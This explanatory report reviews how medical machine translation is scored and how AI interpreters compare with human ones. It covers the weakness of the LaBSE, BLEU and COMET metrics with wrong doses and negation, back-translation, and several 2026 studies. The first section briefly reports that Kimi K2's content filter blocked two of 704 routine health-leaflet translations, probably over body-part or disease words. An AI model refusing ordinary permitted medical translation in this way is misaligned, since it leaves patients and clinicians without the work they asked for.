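Bilingual raters found far more serious errors in machine translations into Haitian Creole and Somali than into Spanish. A 2026 study that scored translations with software found almost no difference between languages with a lot of digital text and languages with little. Newer models and simpler texts probably explain part of the disagreement. Much of the rest comes from the scores, which measure how similar two texts are and change little when one wrong word reverses an instruction.

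### Four models and 22 leaflets

In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, posted in March 2026, Chukwuebuka Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested four large language models available in late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model translated 22 English documents into eight languages. Half the documents were vaccine information sheets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and half were American Cancer Society leaflets. Kimi K2's content filter blocked two of the 704 translations, probably because of words for body parts or diseases, which left 702.

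The team grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web that developers use to train language models. It classed four languages with more than 1 percent as high-resource, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole, with less than 0.1 percent, as low-resource. The same model then translated each text back into English in a separate session, without access to the original, and software compared the two English versions. On LaBSE, where a perfect match scores 1, the low-resource languages averaged 0.952 and the high-resource languages 0.948 (p = 0.066).

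| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Back-translation compared with the English original (LaBSE) | Translation compared with a professional's (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.67% | 0.976 | 41.6 |
| Haitian Creole | 0.003% | 0.955 | 37.2 |
| Spanish | 4.41% | 0.954 | 54.3 |
| Vietnamese | 1.08% | 0.953 | 50.1 |
| Tagalog | 0.008% | 0.950 | 43.8 |
| Russian | 6.48% | 0.945 | 33.4 |
| Chinese | 6.18% | 0.942 | 15.5 |
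| Korean | 0.80% | 0.937 | 21.7 |

The researchers treat a LaBSE difference of 0.05 as meaningful, and the eight languages span only 0.039. By that standard, no two languages had meaningfully different scores, including Spanish and Chinese, which raters in Seattle had judged very far apart when they assessed an older system on different texts. Scores varied more by document type than by language, averaging 0.984 for the cancer leaflets and 0.919 for the vaccine sheets.

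### What the scores measure

LaBSE is a Google model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. Google trained it on pairs of translated sentences, so that a sentence and its translation get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the score is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LaBSE's training suits it to finding a sentence's translation among millions of candidates, a task it can do well even if it places "take" and "do not take" close together. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020) reports that LaBSE did worse than other models at matching human judgements of how similar two English sentences are. Its developers suspected that training on translations had made it good at detecting equal meaning but poor at grading partial overlap.

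According to Hugging Face, which hosts a widely used copy of LaBSE, the model reads at most 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 English words. The software drops any text after that. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) avoided this limit by scoring 250-word portions and averaging the results. Anyaegbuna and colleagues do not say whether they split their leaflets. When they compared English documents with copies containing the same sentences in shuffled order, the score fell to 0.81. LaBSE may simply be sensitive to order, but the score would also drop if the model read only the opening of each document. In that case, an error on the second page could not affect the score.

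COMET is a model trained to predict the ratings that people gave to earlier machine translations, whereas BLEU counts matching runs of words. COMET uses XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in 100 languages, to turn the source text, the machine translation and a professional translation into numbers. It then estimates the rating a person would give. The original models were trained only on language pairs that included English, according to *COMET* (2020), though they also worked on three pairs without it.

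### The study's five checks

When the models' translations were translated back into English, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.987 on LaBSE, GPT-5.1 0.957, Kimi K2 0.940 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.921. As a benchmark, the researchers also had the models back-translate professional translations of the same documents, which scored 0.928 to 0.942. When Claude did the back-translating, its own translations scored 0.045 higher than the professional ones. This is more likely because the method rewards literal translation than because Claude translated better than the professionals. If a translator splits a long sentence or explains a term, the back-translation is less like the original English, even though a patient may understand the translation better.

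When compared with professional translations, all four models scored between 0.871 and 0.876 on COMET. The languages did differ here, with 0.879 for the high-resource group and 0.837 for the low-resource group (p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that translators into Spanish or Chinese follow more settled conventions, which the models have learned. The gap could also come from worse translation into the low-resource languages, or from a scoring model that is less accurate in those languages. XLM-RoBERTa's training text included Tagalog but not Haitian Creole. The very low BLEU score for Chinese is probably a technical fault, because Chinese has no spaces between words and software that splits text at spaces treats whole clauses as single words.

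A model that back-translates its own output might understand its odd phrasing better than a reader would. The researchers therefore had other models do the back-translation and compared 1,550 pairs of scores. The average changed by less than 0.001, and Claude's fell by 0.011. This makes it unlikely that models were recognising their own phrasing, but all strong models may still be good at guessing what a faulty sentence was meant to say.

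**Agreement between models.** In 1,047 comparisons, the models' translations of the same document scored 0.946 against each other. Haitian Creole had the lowest agreement, at 0.934, and this time the differences between the three resource groups were statistically significant. The researchers argue that a model with a systematic fault would stand out from the other three. However, the four models were trained on much of the same web text, and if they all translated the clinical "hold" as "keep", they would still agree with each other.

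If a model leaves "chemotherapy" in English, the word is bound to survive translation back into English. The researchers counted how many of 213 English medical terms remained in each translation: 68 percent in Tagalog, 24 percent in Haitian Creole and 21 percent in Spanish. Across the two low-resource languages together, translations with more English words scored no higher. For Tagalog alone there was a weak positive link (0.19, p = 0.079), so the English words may have raised its scores slightly. English terms may also be the right choice for many Tagalog speakers, but LaBSE does not measure whether a patient knows them.

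### How much has improved

The study's discussion section calls the low-resource results "equivalent", but its results section states more carefully that the researchers detected no difference and did not demonstrate equivalence. A p-value of 0.066 means that if the two groups really scored the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the groups are equal. To show equivalence, the researchers would have needed to set a margin in advance, as Martos and colleagues did in Seattle.

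Still, the models have probably improved. Brewster and colleagues found clinically significant errors in a third of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole translations in 2024, and the models that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested are considerably newer. Merx and colleagues found that a recent language model could translate health texts in low-resource languages better than an older translation system.

Stronger evidence comes from a harder test by Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They had models translate English texts through four languages in a row and then back into English. Another model compared the result with the original and deducted points for each error. A critical error took off 25 points and a text needed 80 out of 100 to pass, so one critical error was enough to fail it. When Gemini 3 Flash translated texts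 through Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, 93 percent of them passed.

A current model can therefore probably translate a vaccine leaflet into Tagalog or Haitian Creole much better than the tools of 2023 could. But these leaflets are easy to translate, because editors have already written them in clear English for patients. A discharge instruction that a doctor typed in a hurry, with abbreviations and spelling errors, is harder. Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that their data do not justify relaxing human review of critical documents.

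### Leaflets the models may have seen

The researchers chose these 22 documents because professional translations existed in all eight languages. Those translations are on public websites, so the models may have been trained on them. The risk is greatest for Haitian Creole, which has so little text online that official health leaflets probably make up much of its medical writing.

To test for memorisation, Anyaegbuna and colleagues shuffled the sentences in ten documents and had the models translate them again. They expected a model that had memorised a leaflet to score lower when the order changed. Ten of twelve combinations of model and language showed no significant change. The two exceptions were both in Tagalog, where Claude's score fell by 6 percent and Gemini's rose by 3 percent. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce two or more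 significant results about 12 percent of the time, so these two may not reflect real effects.

Shuffling is a weak test, however, because a model that has learned an English sentence together with its published translation can reproduce that translation wherever the sentence appears. The BLEU scores are better evidence against copying, because a model that copied the published Haitian Creole text would score close to 100 against it, and the average was 37. The models may still have picked up vocabulary and set phrases from the leaflets. Testing them on new, unpublished documents would show how much this helped.

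### A wrong dose with a high score

Suppose a leaflet contains this instruction:

*Take 1 tablet every 8 hours with food. You should not take more than 3 tablets in 24 hours.*

Each of the three translations below contains one change, which the back-translation reproduces. In the first row, "food" has become "meals", which is harmless. In the second, "every 8 hours" has become "every 6 hours", which raises the daily dose by a third. In the last, "not" is missing, so the patient reads that she should take more than three tablets a day.

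| Change in the back-translation | Matching single words | Matching runs of four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "food" becomes "meals" | 18 of 19 | 12 of 16 | 84.9 |
| "8 hours" becomes "6 hours" | 18 of 19 | 12 of 16 | 84.9 |
| "not" is missing | 18 of 18 | 12 of 15 | 85.2 |

BLEU combines the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words and lowers the score slightly if the text is too short. It gives the harmless change and the wrong dose the same score, and the reversed instruction a slightly higher one. All three scores are well above 68.7, the average BLEU for Claude's back-translations in the study. In a leaflet of several hundred words, a single change would move the score by less than a point.

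Scores like LaBSE compare meaning instead of words, but many of them also react weakly to negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, another multilingual model that turns sentences into numbers. Two long sentences, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) compared 60 such models, and most rated a sentence as closer to its own negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. Neither result comes from a medical text, but a dose instruction depends on small words like "not".

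COMET notices critical errors more often than BLEU does. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, took good English translations, planted one error in each and checked whether 14 scores preferred the intact version. COMET did so for 96 percent of the critical errors and BLEU for 80 percent. The size of the penalty is a different matter. The team measured it as

z = (score of the good translation − score of the damaged one) / (score of the good translation − score of an empty text)

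For the scores based on trained models, a wrong number gave a z of 0.004 to 0.07. Repeating the last word of a sentence four times gave 0.09 to 0.72, even though it would only annoy a reader, not mislead them.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found the same weakness in German and English. Replacing one digit in a number lowered the COMET score by 0.04 in translations into English, while replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.41. They retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial errors in numbers and names, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Both studies used versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021, and later versions may penalize number errors more heavily.

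Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, made COMET-type scores more sensitive to critical errors by adding word-level information during training. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes two scoring models retrained on examples of negation. Anyaegbuna and colleagues used the ordinary versions, which they warn may miss invented dosages and reversed instructions.

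### Errors that disappear on the way back

Back-translation can also remove an error before software scores the text. In the test by Khoong and colleagues, Google Translate turned an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine into Spanish that told the patient to keep it. If the Spanish verb were *mantener*, which can mean "keep" or "hold", a model translating it back could well write "hold the medicine". The English would match the original exactly, although a patient following the Spanish would still take the drug.

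Researchers noticed the problem long before large language models. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, summarises early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" produced a perfect back-translation. The same work found almost no relation between the BLEU score of a translation and that of its back-translation. Later studies that compared meaning instead of words ranked whole systems more successfully, but their scores remained weak for single sentences. This kind of score therefore gives a hospital little help in judging whether a particular instruction is safe.

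Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, measured how often errors disappear in back-translation. They planted critical errors in professional translations of COVID-19 texts, had Google Translate put the texts back into English and asked GPT-4 whether each error was still recognisable. In Spanish, French, Hindi and Tagalog, 83 to 94 percent of the errors were still recognisable, depending on the language and type of error. The rate was lowest for Tagalog translations with missing words. These errors were artificial, and GPT-4 may have misjudged some, but the result suggests that back-translation into good English preserves most mistakes in well-supported languages. More mistakes are lost afterwards, when a score like LaBSE gives the surviving ones almost no weight.

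Their own method checks for mistakes more directly. A language model writes questions about the English original, such as how many tablets to take, and answers them from both the original and the back-translation. Different answers suggest an error. On biomedical texts with errors that professional translators had marked, the method correctly accepted or rejected translations 76 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a similarity score on the back-translation.

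Skorobogat and colleagues give another reason not to dismiss back-translation. Models they told to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of correcting it. The back-translation scores also closely matched the preferences of people using the same models (0.94, where 1 is a perfect match), though the researchers measured this for only six models and seven languages with plenty of text. Patients would notice clumsy wording or the wrong level of formality in a translation, but the researchers acknowledge that a good result in English can hide these problems.

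### Languages the scoring software cannot read

Skorobogat and colleagues also found that pass rates dropped steeply for languages with less text available. One chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 59 percent of the texts in these two chains and the next-best model on 32 percent, while more than half of the 22 models and settings passed on under 3 percent. Results for Tagalog and Haitian Creole are a poor guide to how well models handle such languages.

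Scores that compare two texts in the patient's language have an additional weakness, because they depend on how well the scoring model handles that language. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, compared automatic scores with the judgements of people who speak these two West African languages. They used BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using numerical representations from the language model XLM-RoBERTa. That model's training text included Hausa but not Fongbe, which 2.3 million people speak. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.884 in Fongbe and 0.878 in Hausa, but human raters gave its Fongbe 1.03 out of 5 and its Hausa 4.19.

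BERTScore was high for translations that people found unusable because XLM-RoBERTa gave almost the same numbers to any text in either language. Two different Fongbe texts had an average similarity of 0.996, whatever they meant. COMET failed in another way, ranking the small model Qwen2.5-7B first of four in Fongbe, although that model's BLEU score was 0.53 out of 100. The human ratings covered only 50 sentences per language, and some of the Fongbe reference translations were faulty, including one written in Chinese, but neither problem could explain the high BERTScore.

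Other African languages show the same pattern. *IrokoBench* (2024) used a version of COMET built for African languages and found that its scores did not track translation quality in Lingala, Twi and Wolof, which its base model does not cover. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) got better results for several languages by switching to a base model trained on more text in African languages. Results also improved for Kikuyu and Luo, which that model does not cover, so text in related languages can help. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET agreed well with human judgements even though it was not trained on ratings of Esperanto translations. But its base model, XLM-RoBERTa, was trained on Esperanto text, and Esperanto's vocabulary comes mostly from European languages that the model covers well.

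Q'anjob'al has neither advantage. No Mayan language is among the 109 that LaBSE covers or the 100 in XLM-RoBERTa's training text. Back-translation avoids part of the problem because the software compares English with English, but a model must first translate the Q'anjob'al. A model that handles the language poorly may turn a correct sentence into nonsense, which would make a good translation look bad. It may also pick up a few Spanish loanwords, fill in the rest with what medical leaflets usually contain and produce a plausible English page, in which case the score would reflect the model's training on leaflets and not the quality of the translation.

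Someone who doesn't know the language can calculate BLEU and ChrF, but only with a professional translation for comparison. Different spellings and long words lower both scores even when the meaning is right. *FUSE* (2025) describes a score for Indigenous languages of the Americas that combines similarity of spelling, sound and meaning. The score won a 2025 competition for matching human ratings, but its developers had to train it on such ratings, and nobody appears to have collected any for medical Q'anjob'al.

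Adjovi and colleagues recommend testing a meaning-based score on pairs of unrelated texts before trusting it in a new language. If these pairs come out above 0.9, the score is probably unreliable. The 3,014 Q'anjob'al sentences in MayanV would be enough to try this.

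## AI interpreting of speech compared with human interpreters

Software that translates a leaflet well may still fail in conversation, because it first has to recognise what each person says. Few studies have compared AI with human interpreters on medical speech. In the most direct comparison, from 2026, Google Translate's voice mode made clinically significant errors in a third of doctors' statements, compared with about one in twenty for trained interpreters. The gap is much smaller with scripted Spanish. Almost all the tests used recordings or scripts, so they leave out most of what an interpreter does when a conversation goes wrong.

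### How errors add up over a conversation

Google Translate's voice mode is a three-step chain, according to *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare*, so it gets a turn right only if every step does. Let r be the share of turns that the recogniser transcribes correctly, t the share that the translation model would get right from a perfect transcript, and n the number of turns. Then

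faulty turns = n × (1 − r × t)

These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study. If an AI interpreter recognizes 97 percent of turns correctly and translates 95 percent of those correctly, about 3 turns go wrong in a consultation of 40. If the patient speaks a dialect, the rates might fall to 85 and 90 percent, and about 9 turns would go wrong. That is nearly one in four, although neither step fails more than 15 percent of the time.

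The formula assumes that the two steps fail independently and that their errors never cancel. Real failures probably overlap, since a mumbled, half-finished sentence is hard to transcribe and translate. If they overlapped completely, the counts would fall to 2 and 6. A translation model can also sometimes recover the right word from a bad transcript. But many visits are longer than 40 turns. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, 20 real heart and lung consultations averaged 122.5 exchanges. At that length, the two sets of rates would give about 10 and 29 faulty turns.

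*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper by developers of a telephone assistant for patients, reports that speech recognisers may write the Spanish *sí* ("yes") as the letter C, "sea" or "see", which can corrupt a patient's answer to a question about treatment. It also reports that general Arabic recognisers often have a word error rate above 30 percent on the names of medicines.

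Interpreting errors can also end up in the doctor's notes, where the next doctor may have no reason to doubt them. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged visits in which the interpreter made scripted mistakes. They used two companies' AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. More than half of the mistakes reached the notes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient's speech did so more often than mistakes in interpreting the doctor's.

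### Fourteen statements by real doctors

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages selected from recordings of real outpatient visits. In each passage, a doctor explains something, such as the signs of low blood sugar or the reason for a kidney test. The passages run from 33 to 140 words and keep the hesitations and unfinished sentences of ordinary speech.

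In early 2026 a researcher read each passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. One interpreter per language interpreted the same passages from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated both versions back into English, and two researchers compared the results with what the doctor had said. A clinician who did not know which version came from the app decided which errors mattered clinically.

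| Language | App: passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreter: passages with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All six | 33.3% | 4.8% |

The app's rate was 14.3 percent for Spanish and Vietnamese, which the researchers call commonly spoken, and 42.9 percent for the other four languages. Scarce data cannot fully explain the gap, because Arabic has plenty of text. In one translation that the clinician marked as clinically significant, the app changed "every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "if you don't have a headache every morning". In another, it turned an explanation of autoimmune disease as the body attacking itself into something about "self-prevention".

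The abstract of the March 2026 preprint, *There's not an APP for That*, mistakenly gives the number of languages as seven. The preprint's text and table cover six, and the published abstract says six. The preprint's abstract also calls the interpreters certified, but none held certification from the National Board of Certified Medical Interpreters. They were fluent in both languages and had completed one of two four-week courses. The study therefore compares the app with the kind of interpreter a community clinic might realistically get.

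The test used only fourteen passages and one interpreter per language. It included no patient speech, so it did not measure how well the app handles accents, pain or a quiet voice. The app also had the easier listening task, because it was given one researcher's reading while the interpreters worked from clinic recordings. On the other hand, a 140-word passage is longer than a doctor would normally say to a phone or an interpreter without a break.

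The marking may also have been uneven, because although the two researchers agreed well on 20 practice passages, one then marked all the app's versions and the other all the interpreters'. The clinician saw only the passages they had flagged, so the app's error count would be higher if its marker was stricter. The gap between the app's 28 errors and the interpreters' 4 is probably too wide for this to explain.

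The Amharic interpreter's three clinically significant errors, against the app's four, look like evidence that human interpreting is weak in some languages too. The researchers' statistics suggest caution. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the passages where one version failed and the other did not:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b counts the passages where only the app failed and c those where only the interpreter did. The app had 28 failures and the interpreters had 4, so b − c is 24. The paper gives χ² as 24.0, so b + c must also be 24 and c must be zero. The app therefore also failed on all 4 passages that an interpreter got clinically wrong. Those passages may have been hard to follow in English, or the Amharic back-translator may have introduced errors into both versions. Feinberg and colleagues list both a weak interpreter and faulty back-translation among the possible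 causes.

### A feverish child in Toronto

*Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested Google Translate's conversation mode on speech in both directions. Between February and April 2023, a professional interpreter played the parent of a child with a cough and fever, and a clinician fluent in the same language played an English-speaking doctor. They used one script of 109 paragraphs in five languages.

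The phone showed a transcript of each speaker's words before it read out the translation. A speaker who saw a mistake in the transcript stopped and repeated the paragraph, up to twice. The researchers counted a paragraph as a success if it came out right the first time or after a repeat.

| Language | Right first time | Right after repeats | Errors that nobody caught from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
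| French | 86.2% | 95.4% | 2 |
| Arabic | 91.7% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Spanish | 76.1% | 93.6% | 4 |
| Mandarin | 84.4% | 87.2% | 12 |
| Urdu | 79.8% | 83.5% | 11 |

Repeating a phrase helped most in Spanish, because most of the Spanish errors were speech recognition errors, which the speaker could see in the transcript. The same kind of error occurred in English when the recogniser wrote "little one" as "Italy won". Translation errors are harder to catch because the transcript is correct and only the translation is wrong. The app translated "he's pretty congested" into French that means "he is really pissed off". In Arabic, Urdu and Mandarin, it translated "congestion" as a traffic jam.

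Numbers caused the most worrying errors. An Urdu-speaking parent said that the child would normally have had two or three extra nappies, but the app interpreted this as "between one and 2000 diapers". Doctors ask about wet nappies to judge whether a child is dehydrated. The app interpreted the child's temperature correctly only if the parent said the number in English, which only some Urdu-speaking families do. In Mandarin, a Taiwanese pronunciation could lead it to confuse four and ten. Of the 20 paragraphs with medical terms, it misinterpreted ten in Urdu and four in Arabic at the first attempt.

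The app did better from English than into English, the reverse of the usual pattern for written text. The likely reason is speech recognition, because the recogniser supports English best and the patient speaks another language. A test that uses only doctors' speech, like the one by Feinberg and colleagues, probably measures the app in its stronger direction.

The conditions of the Toronto test helped the app in other ways. Both speakers were bilingual professionals who could tell when something had gone wrong, whereas a parent who cannot read could not have checked the transcript at all. The scores for Arabic and Mandarin apply to formal Arabic and the standard Mandarin of mainland China, and the app did worse with dialects. Each language had a single session of about three hours, and the researchers warn that another speaker or a noisier room would change the figures. The software is also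 more than three years old.

### How many errors human interpreters make

The Toronto test did not include a human interpreter for comparison, but Brandenberger and colleagues suggest that Google Translate, used carefully, might make fewer errors than people do. They cite a 2003 study by Glenn Flores and colleagues, who found an average of 31 interpreting errors per visit in recorded paediatric consultations, more than half of which affected understanding. That study covered only 13 visits, some interpreted by hospital interpreters and others by a nurse, a social worker or a sibling, so the average is not an error rate for professional interpreters.

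In a later study by the same group, *Errors of medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences*, Flores and colleagues (2012) analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Among errors by professional interpreters, 12 percent could have had clinical consequences. The share was 22 percent for ad hoc interpreters, such as relatives and untrained staff, and 20 percent when no interpreter was present. Among professionals, it was 2 percent for those with at least 100 hours of training and 12 percent for those with less.

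These percentages are shares of errors, so the 12 percent can't be compared with the 4.8 percent in Feinberg and colleagues' table, which is a share of passages. Comparisons within the study are still useful. On this measure, using a relative as interpreter was no better than having no interpreter, and training made more difference than professional status. Interpreters fresh from a four-week course, like those in the 2026 test, may well have had fewer than 100 hours of training.

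The figure for ad hoc interpreters matters because the alternative to software is often a relative. Professional interpreters are often absent even where a hospital pays for them. Brandenberger and colleagues cite a children's emergency department where staff used them for 15 percent of the patients who did not speak a local language, although a phone interpreting service ran day and night. Neither the Toronto test nor Feinberg and colleagues' study compared the app with a bilingual relative, so neither shows which a clinic without an interpreter should prefer.

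### Spanish from a script

Software has come closest to human interpreters in Spanish. Lee et al. (2023) compared Google Translate, iTranslate and Microsoft Translator with professional interpreters on 105 phrases in each direction between English and Spanish and between English and Mandarin. None of the three was suitable for safe two-way conversation, according to a later paper from the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston.

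*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI interpreter that the same university developed. Native speakers acted out three ear, nose and throat visits from scripts totalling 33 lines. LingualAI and two certified interpreters interpreted every line, and nine bilingual clinicians scored unlabelled recordings from 1 to 5. The researchers used the same kind of pass mark as the Seattle study of discharge instructions, here with a margin of 0.3 points.

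LingualAI passed on medical terms, meaning and completeness, where the human interpreters scored 0.07, 0.13 and 0.14 higher, respectively. It failed on the other nine qualities, including clarity, grammar and cultural appropriateness. The largest gap was in fluency, where LingualAI scored 3.72 and the interpreters scored 4.86. Clinicians were also less confident about using the software's version with a patient, scoring it 4.22, compared with 4.82 for the interpreters' version. They complained of flat intonation and misplaced pauses, for instance in a question about rinsing with budesonide, a steroid.

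The result on meaning is encouraging but fragile. With a stricter margin of 0.2 points, only the score for terms still passed. Agreement between raters was poor (0.31 out of 1), and only four of them stayed for the third script. A synthetic voice is easy to recognise, so some raters may have marked it down for being a machine. The paper reports average scores but no count of dangerous errors. The scripts also lacked the interruptions, background noise and half-sentences that a speech recogniser would have to handle in a clinic.

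LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds per translation. The researchers consider this a normal pause in conversation. That seems generous, since it would add more than six minutes of waiting to a visit of 40 turns. They estimate that running the system for a ten-minute conversation costs three to four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a phone or video interpreter. Their estimate covers only computing, so a hospital buying such a product would pay more.

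Newer systems may have narrowed the gap further. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students at simultaneous interpreting from English into Chinese. On a planned formal speech, the strongest system conveyed the meaning as well as some of the best human participants. Even where overall scores were similar, people and software often made different kinds of errors. The material was not medical, and a prepared speech is very different from a worried parent's account of the night before. Still, the results suggest that a 2023 test of Google Translate may not show the limit of what software can do.

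### What companies say about their own products

Vendors make much stronger claims than university researchers. In its launch announcement on the site of the start-up programme Y Combinator, Opalite Health describes the translation quality of its AI interpreter as "proven to be superior to certified medical interpreters". The announcement cites no study, names no language, gives no error rate and does not identify the interpreters. Opalite also advertises that its product writes the visit note automatically, so an interpreting error could pass into the record, as happened with the AI scribes.

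Another company does give numbers. Its co-founder, Heldenberg, reports in *No Barrier AI Outperforms Traditional Medical Interpreters in First Study* that its product made 64 errors on 91 medical sentences (0.7 per sentence), while two phone interpreting agencies made 135 and 187 (about 1.5 and 2.1 per sentence). The company's own team wrote the sentences. A hospital cannot tell from these totals how many of the errors mattered. The test also used isolated sentences, whereas an interpreter in a consultation has heard what came before and can ask about it.

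Companies that sell human interpreting also have a commercial interest in these comparisons. One of them, Jeenie (2026), publicises a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients reviewed an AI interpreter and a human one on video. Jeenie supplied the human interpreters. The study's headline finding is that the patients' preferences depended on the context. It did not measure accuracy.

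There is little independent evidence comparing AI interpreters with human ones. According to Specialist Language Courses, which teaches medical English, a team at Mass General Brigham and Harvard Medical School reported in a May 2026 research agenda that annual publications on AI in health care had grown from about 11,500 in 2019 to more than 28,000 by 2024, but that few of them examined AI interpreters. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, a review, found no AI application that reproduced the work of an in-person interpreter. Nobody appears to have compared an AI interpreter with a human one in Q'anjob'al, Mam or any other Indigenous language of the Americas.

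### What interpreters do besides convey words

Several passages in Feinberg and colleagues' test end with a question to the patient. One doctor explains low blood sugar, mentions "DKA" without explaining it (diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes), and finishes with "Does that make sense?" The test recording stopped before the answer given in the clinic, so neither the app nor the interpreter had to interpret a hesitant yes, and no interpreter could ask the doctor what DKA meant.

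Recorded tests leave out one of a human interpreter's main safeguards, the ability to stop the conversation. They also leave out things that make interpreters worse, such as tiredness and a bad phone line. It is hard to know which omission matters more, but software has the most trouble replacing the ability to stop the conversation.

Urdu and Mandarin have no word for the crackles and wheezes that doctors hear through a stethoscope, so the app in the Toronto test imitated the sounds, which could startle a parent. It translated "vagina", which has no commonly used term in Urdu, as a poetic phrase about the channel where menstrual blood flows, which few parents would understand. A human interpreter could have asked the doctor for an explanation to convey instead. The app also addressed everyone informally and often changed "she" to "he" without checking who the child was.

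Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, calls this problem a "confidence illusion". Human interpreters can signal that they are unsure, she argues, while software sounds equally confident whether its translation is right or wrong. In her invented example, a patient describes chest tightness with an idiom, the software renders it as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor puts off further tests. The word "discomfort" would give no one a reason to check, whereas a trained interpreter would be expected to ask what the patient meant.

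LingualAI's developers designed it to monitor its own confidence and call in a certified interpreter when that confidence is low, a term is ambiguous or the conversation is serious. Singh and colleagues did not test whether it does so at the right moments. The hard cases are errors made with high confidence, such as a clear transcript of "fifty" when the doctor said "fifteen".

Doctors are also unreliable judges of whether patients have understood them. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations through voice translation, in which health professionals reported achieving their goals in more than 80 percent of visits but were satisfied with communication quality in only 54 percent. Both figures are the professionals' own assessments, not checks of what patients understood.

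The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), the US body that publishes a code of ethics for medical interpreters, notes that interpreters often convey words but also act as guardians of health literacy and as cultural brokers (NCIHC, 2025). For example, an interpreter may notice that a patient has stopped asking questions and tell the doctor. A phone interpreter, like software without a camera, cannot see a puzzled look, but can still hear a long silence or an answer that does not fit the question.

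This matters most for patients whose chart lists their second language. If a Mam speaker answers *sí* to every question in Spanish, as Mario Perez Domingo did at the border, an AI interpreter could correctly translate each *sí* as "yes" and make no errors by any of the measures above. A human Spanish interpreter might notice after the third or fourth yes that the patient is not following, and ask the doctor to find someone who speaks Mam.

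## What happens in hospitals and clinics

Doctors, nurses and patients use translation apps in hospitals and clinics, mostly when they cannot get an interpreter and often unofficially. Official pilots mainly cover Spanish and other common languages, and in most of them a person corrects the output. Speakers of Indigenous languages from Latin America often have neither a working app nor an interpreter, so most of the failures they describe come from that lack rather than from machine errors.

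### Apps in everyday use

General-purpose translation apps are common where interpreters are scarce. *Language Assistance Services in Nonfederally Funded Safety-Net Medical Clinics* (Denson and Graves, 2022) surveyed US clinics that treat poor and uninsured patients. These clinics receive no federal money, so the federal duty to provide interpreters does not apply to them. Of the 216 clinics that replied between October 2019 and March 2020, 48 percent said they used Google Translate with patients. Only 23 percent could promptly get a professional interpreter by phone, 19 percent in person and 7 percent by video. Three-quarters could promptly call on a patient's relative or friend, and half on the patient's child.

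The 48 percent figure is a weak guide to hospitals in 2026. These clinics are among the least able to pay for interpreters, only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and the survey predates ChatGPT. It also recorded which tools a clinic used but not how often, so a clinic that had used the app once to give a patient directions counted the same as one that used it for every prescription.

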